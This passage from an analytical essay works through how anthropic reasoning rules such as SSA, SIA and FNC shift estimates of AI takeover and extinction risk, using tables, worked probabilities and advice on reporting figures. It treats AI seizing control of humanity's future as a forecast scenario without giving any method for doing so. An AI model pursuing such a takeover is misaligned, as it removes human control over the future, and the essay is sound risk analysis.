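| Rule and reference class | Human-directed expansion (forecaster who fears takeover) | Disaster (same forecaster) | Disaster (forecaster who fears extinction) |
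|---|---|---|---|
| No anthropic update | 10% | 30% | 43% |
| SSA or FIC, people up to our stage | 10% | 30% | 43% |
| SSA or FIC, all humans | 0.03% | 83% | 92% |
| SSA or FIC, all minds | practically 0% | 71% | 91% |
| SIA or FNC | 0.4% | 20% | 50% |

SSA with a wide reference class makes both forecasters much more pessimistic, mostly because it lowers the probability of quiet survival, in which many more people are born. If quiet survival had only twice as many births as extinction, the first forecaster's risk would be 50% with all humans in the class and 33% with all minds. The 83% and 71% therefore depend on a guess about how many people will be born over thousands of years.

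The bottom row also assumes great uncertainty about how often civilisations arise. With a more confident prior, FNC might lower $f$ only to 20%, which would put the two forecasters at 28% and 44%. SIA and FNC would change nothing if the forecasters ignored other civilisations, since each outcome contains one person with their birth rank. If expanding civilisations simulate people like us, SIA may not lower $f$ for the world outside the simulations.

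### Sorting the inputs

The inputs to these estimates differ in how much they depend on the rule. The table keeps the forecaster who mainly fears takeover.

| Input | SIA or FNC | SSA or FIC with a wide class |
|---|---|---|
| When advanced AI arrives | almost no change | almost no change |
| Whether alignment is hard | small change, unless it strongly affects expansion | can look much harder |
| Who controls an expansion, if there is one | AI still has 60% | 60% if machines count, nearly 100% if only humans do |
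| Chance of any expansion | falls from 25% to 1% | rises to 42% with all humans, falls to practically zero with all minds |
| Chance of human-directed expansion | falls from 10% to 0.4% | falls below 0.1% |

The choice of rule hardly changes estimates of when advanced AI will arrive, because the people alive today exist whether it arrives in five years or in twenty. SSA can slightly favor the earlier date if AI then ends human births. At 140 million births a year, the extra 15 years would raise the total number of humans ever born from 100.7 billion to 102.8 billion, so SSA would favor the earlier date by a factor of only 1.02.

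Anthropic rules differ in how much they change the estimated chance that alignment is hard. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and expects 25% of civilisations to expand if it is hard and 30% if it is easy. The 1/*f* rule raises the chance that it is hard from 50% to only 55%. Now suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy, and that if humanity avoids extinction, it survives quietly and has ten times as many births. SSA with all humans in the class then raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 74%. The familiar advice that anthropic arguments don't affect technical questions is therefore much safer to follow under SIA or FNC than under SSA.

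A possible technical plateau in AI is an important exception, even under SIA. Ellery argued that self-copying probes need capable AI to run them, so a plateau might make expansion very difficult. Suppose 0.1% of civilisations expand if there is a plateau and 25% if there isn't. SIA would then raise the alignment fan's probability of a plateau from 10% to 97%, and the risk of doom would fall from 21.6% to 0.8%. If simpler machines could run the probes, so that 20% expanded despite a plateau, the probability of a plateau would rise only to 12% and the risk would stay at about 21%. SIA would not similarly raise the probability of an AI ban on Earth unless most other species would adopt one too.

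Cappelen and colleagues also mention a more exotic survival story, in which God, aliens or the people running a simulation save us. They treat it as a very special case of oversight. SIA can make simulators far more likely, but this is little comfort unless we have reason to think they would rather rescue us than end the simulation.

### What evidence from Earth can do

The 97% probability of a technical plateau is too high given current AI progress. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". If the progress so far is 50 times as likely without a plateau as with one, the probability of a plateau falls from 97% to 36%, and the alignment fan's risk returns to about 15%. This assumes that the original 10% did not already take that progress into account, since otherwise the same evidence would be counted twice.

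Direct evidence about safety changes the odds of disaster by the same factor under every rule. Suppose a method of controlling AI succeeds in tests, and this success is ten times as likely if humanity will avoid disaster as if it won't. For the forecaster who mainly fears takeover, this lowers the risk from 20% to about 2.5% under SIA, from 30% to 4% without an anthropic update, and from 83% to 33% under SSA with all humans in the class. The odds of disaster under SSA are still about 20 times those under SIA, so the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. But a few more results this strong would make the risk low under every rule.

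Evidence can also show that Earth is not a typical civilisation. A forecaster who accepts SIA might give us a 1% chance of expanding and then learn that a self-sustaining factory is running in space. If 80% of civilisations that later expand get this far, and only 4% of the others do, our chance rises to 17%. For the forecaster who mainly fears takeover, the risk of disaster also rises, from 20% to 27%, because futures in which AI might lead the expansion are now more probable. The factory weakens the reason for thinking that a machine takeover would rarely be followed by expansion, although it doesn't make AI any harder to control.

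### Reporting a figure without choosing a rule

A forecaster who is unsure which rule to use can give each one a weight and average the results. Suppose the forecaster who mainly fears takeover puts 40% on SIA or FNC and 20% on each of the three SSA reference classes. The average risk of disaster is then 45%. If the forecaster instead puts 90% on SIA or FNC and divides the rest equally among the SSA reference classes, the average is 25%. Observing the world cannot settle which set of weights to use.

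The forecaster should average the final probabilities, not the multipliers that the rules apply. SIA's multipliers could be in the trillions, whereas an SSA likelihood is never more than 1. A forecaster who treated these numbers as evidence for the rules themselves would almost always end up favoring SIA, however doubtful it had seemed at first.

Averages are also very sensitive to any rule that leaves a probability unusually high. The same forecaster's chance of human-directed expansion is 0.4% under SIA and even lower under SSA with the wide classes, but the average is 2.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the 20% weight on SSA with a reference class of people up to our stage, which keeps the original 10%. Anyone who takes that reference class seriously cannot consistently call human-directed expansion practically impossible.

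A single average of 45% hides how much the estimate depends on the rule, since no rule gives a figure near it. The forecaster would do better to report 30% before anthropic reasoning, about 20% under SIA or FNC, and 70–85% under SSA with a wide class, along with the values of $f$, $a$ and $b$ so that readers who prefer another rule can redo the calculation.

The report should also define the disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological survival, the capacity to maintain a civilisation, and meaningful human agency. The distinction matters under SSA because a disaster could still include many human births. If an AI took control but kept trillions of people alive, SSA would count against that future almost as strongly as against one in which the same number of people governed themselves. Cappelen and colleagues wouldn't count this outcome as doom if people kept enough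 freedom in their personal lives.

Extra decimal places would be misleading. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns that putting numbers on speculation can make it look better founded than it is. An exact anthropic multiplier makes this worse, because a rough guess multiplied by exactly 1,000 is still a rough guess. For policy, it may be more useful to ask whether a decision would change as the estimate moves between 20% and 85%. A cheap safety test is probably worthwhile at either end of that range, but a costly permanent ban might not be.

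Some decisions depend less on the total than on what would happen without us. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* estimates under SIA that other civilisations will already have colonised 95% of the space we could reach by the time we arrive. About 30% of the remaining 5%, or 1.5% of the whole, would have stayed empty without us. If colonisation by others is good, there is less reason to focus on preventing extinction from causes other than AI and more reason to improve the kind of civilisation that Earth sends out; if it is bad, the priorities are reversed. Even someone who rejects SIA would reach the same practical conclusions under most decision theories that look beyond what a choice directly causes.
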